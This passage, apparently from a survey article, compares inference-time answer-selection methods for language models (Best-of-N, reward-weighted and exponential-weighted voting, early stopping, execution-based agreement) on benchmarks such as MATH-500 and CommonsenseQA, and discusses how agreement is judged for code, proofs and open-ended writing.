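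The method beat Best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of base model, reward model and task. On MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-3B, the GRM reward model and 128 samples, it was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for score-weighted voting, 66.4% for plain voting and 64.0% for Best-of-N. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, score-weighted voting fell to 54.9%, while the other methods all reached 76% to 78%. Score-weighted voting may have done worse there because reward models can give negative scores, and adding those up penalises an answer for being common.

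Exponential weights avoid this because they are always positive. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) uses them in a weighted vote on MATH-500, again with Qwen2.5-3B. As N rose from 24 to 512, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 77.8% with the weighted vote but fell from 71.0% to 69.8% with Best-of-N.

Whether weighting votes by reward model scores helps depends on the reward model. With 24 samples and the weakest of four reward models, the weighted vote was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 62.6% for Best-of-N and 75.4% for methods that count votes without scores. With the strongest reward model, the weighted vote reached 78.8%. Weights based on the base model's own confidence look less promising. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, with eight samples per problem, and none was significantly better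 than plain voting after correction for the number of tests.

Agreement can also show when to stop sampling. Singh and Chowdhury stop once there is strong evidence that the base model gives one answer more than half the time. With a limit of 512 samples, their method used 196 on average and matched the accuracy of the full weighted vote. When it stopped early, the answer was right 94.5% of the time. But the method tests only whether an answer is common. In the decoy example, it would usually stop after a few dozen samples and return the ordinary wrong answer, which has a probability of 69%.

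### What counts as agreement

Each of these rules needs a way to decide whether two samples give the same answer. This is easy for multiple-choice questions and fairly easy for mathematics, where software can recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal.

Two correct programs rarely have the same text, but a system can run programs on the same inputs and group the ones whose outputs are identical. Programs that share a bug will then end up in the same group, and so will programs that differ only on untested inputs.

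For questions with numerical answers, running code can also provide better evidence than taking more votes. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the same maths question, and replaced the answer chosen by the original vote when at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and replaced no right ones. With a threshold of five, it corrected 2.8 wrong answers and replaced 0.7 right ones. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning rarely changed the vote. When a more accurate model supplied the extra answers, voting on its answers alone did at least about as well as combining them with the original model's.

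Voting on the conclusion can't help select a proof, because every attempt ends in the same statement. Comparing steps doesn't work well either, since two valid proofs may have none in common. If a proof assistant such as Lean can check the argument, one accepted proof is enough. When a problem asks for both a number and a proof, voting on the number can select an answer with faulty reasoning.

Open-ended writing is harder still because two essays almost never match word for word, so any threshold that requires two copies would discard nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues leave chat, essays and poems as open problems, and Rakhsha and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a final answer.

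Candidate answers can also be compared by similarity instead of exact agreement. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) train a small model to rank candidates by how often they occur, how close they are in meaning to the other candidates and how consistent their reasoning is. The ranker improved on plain voting on three datasets, with the largest gains in question answering. Those tasks still have short answers with a definite meaning. For a story or an essay, ranking by closeness to the other samples would favor the most typical version, which may not be the one readers prefer.
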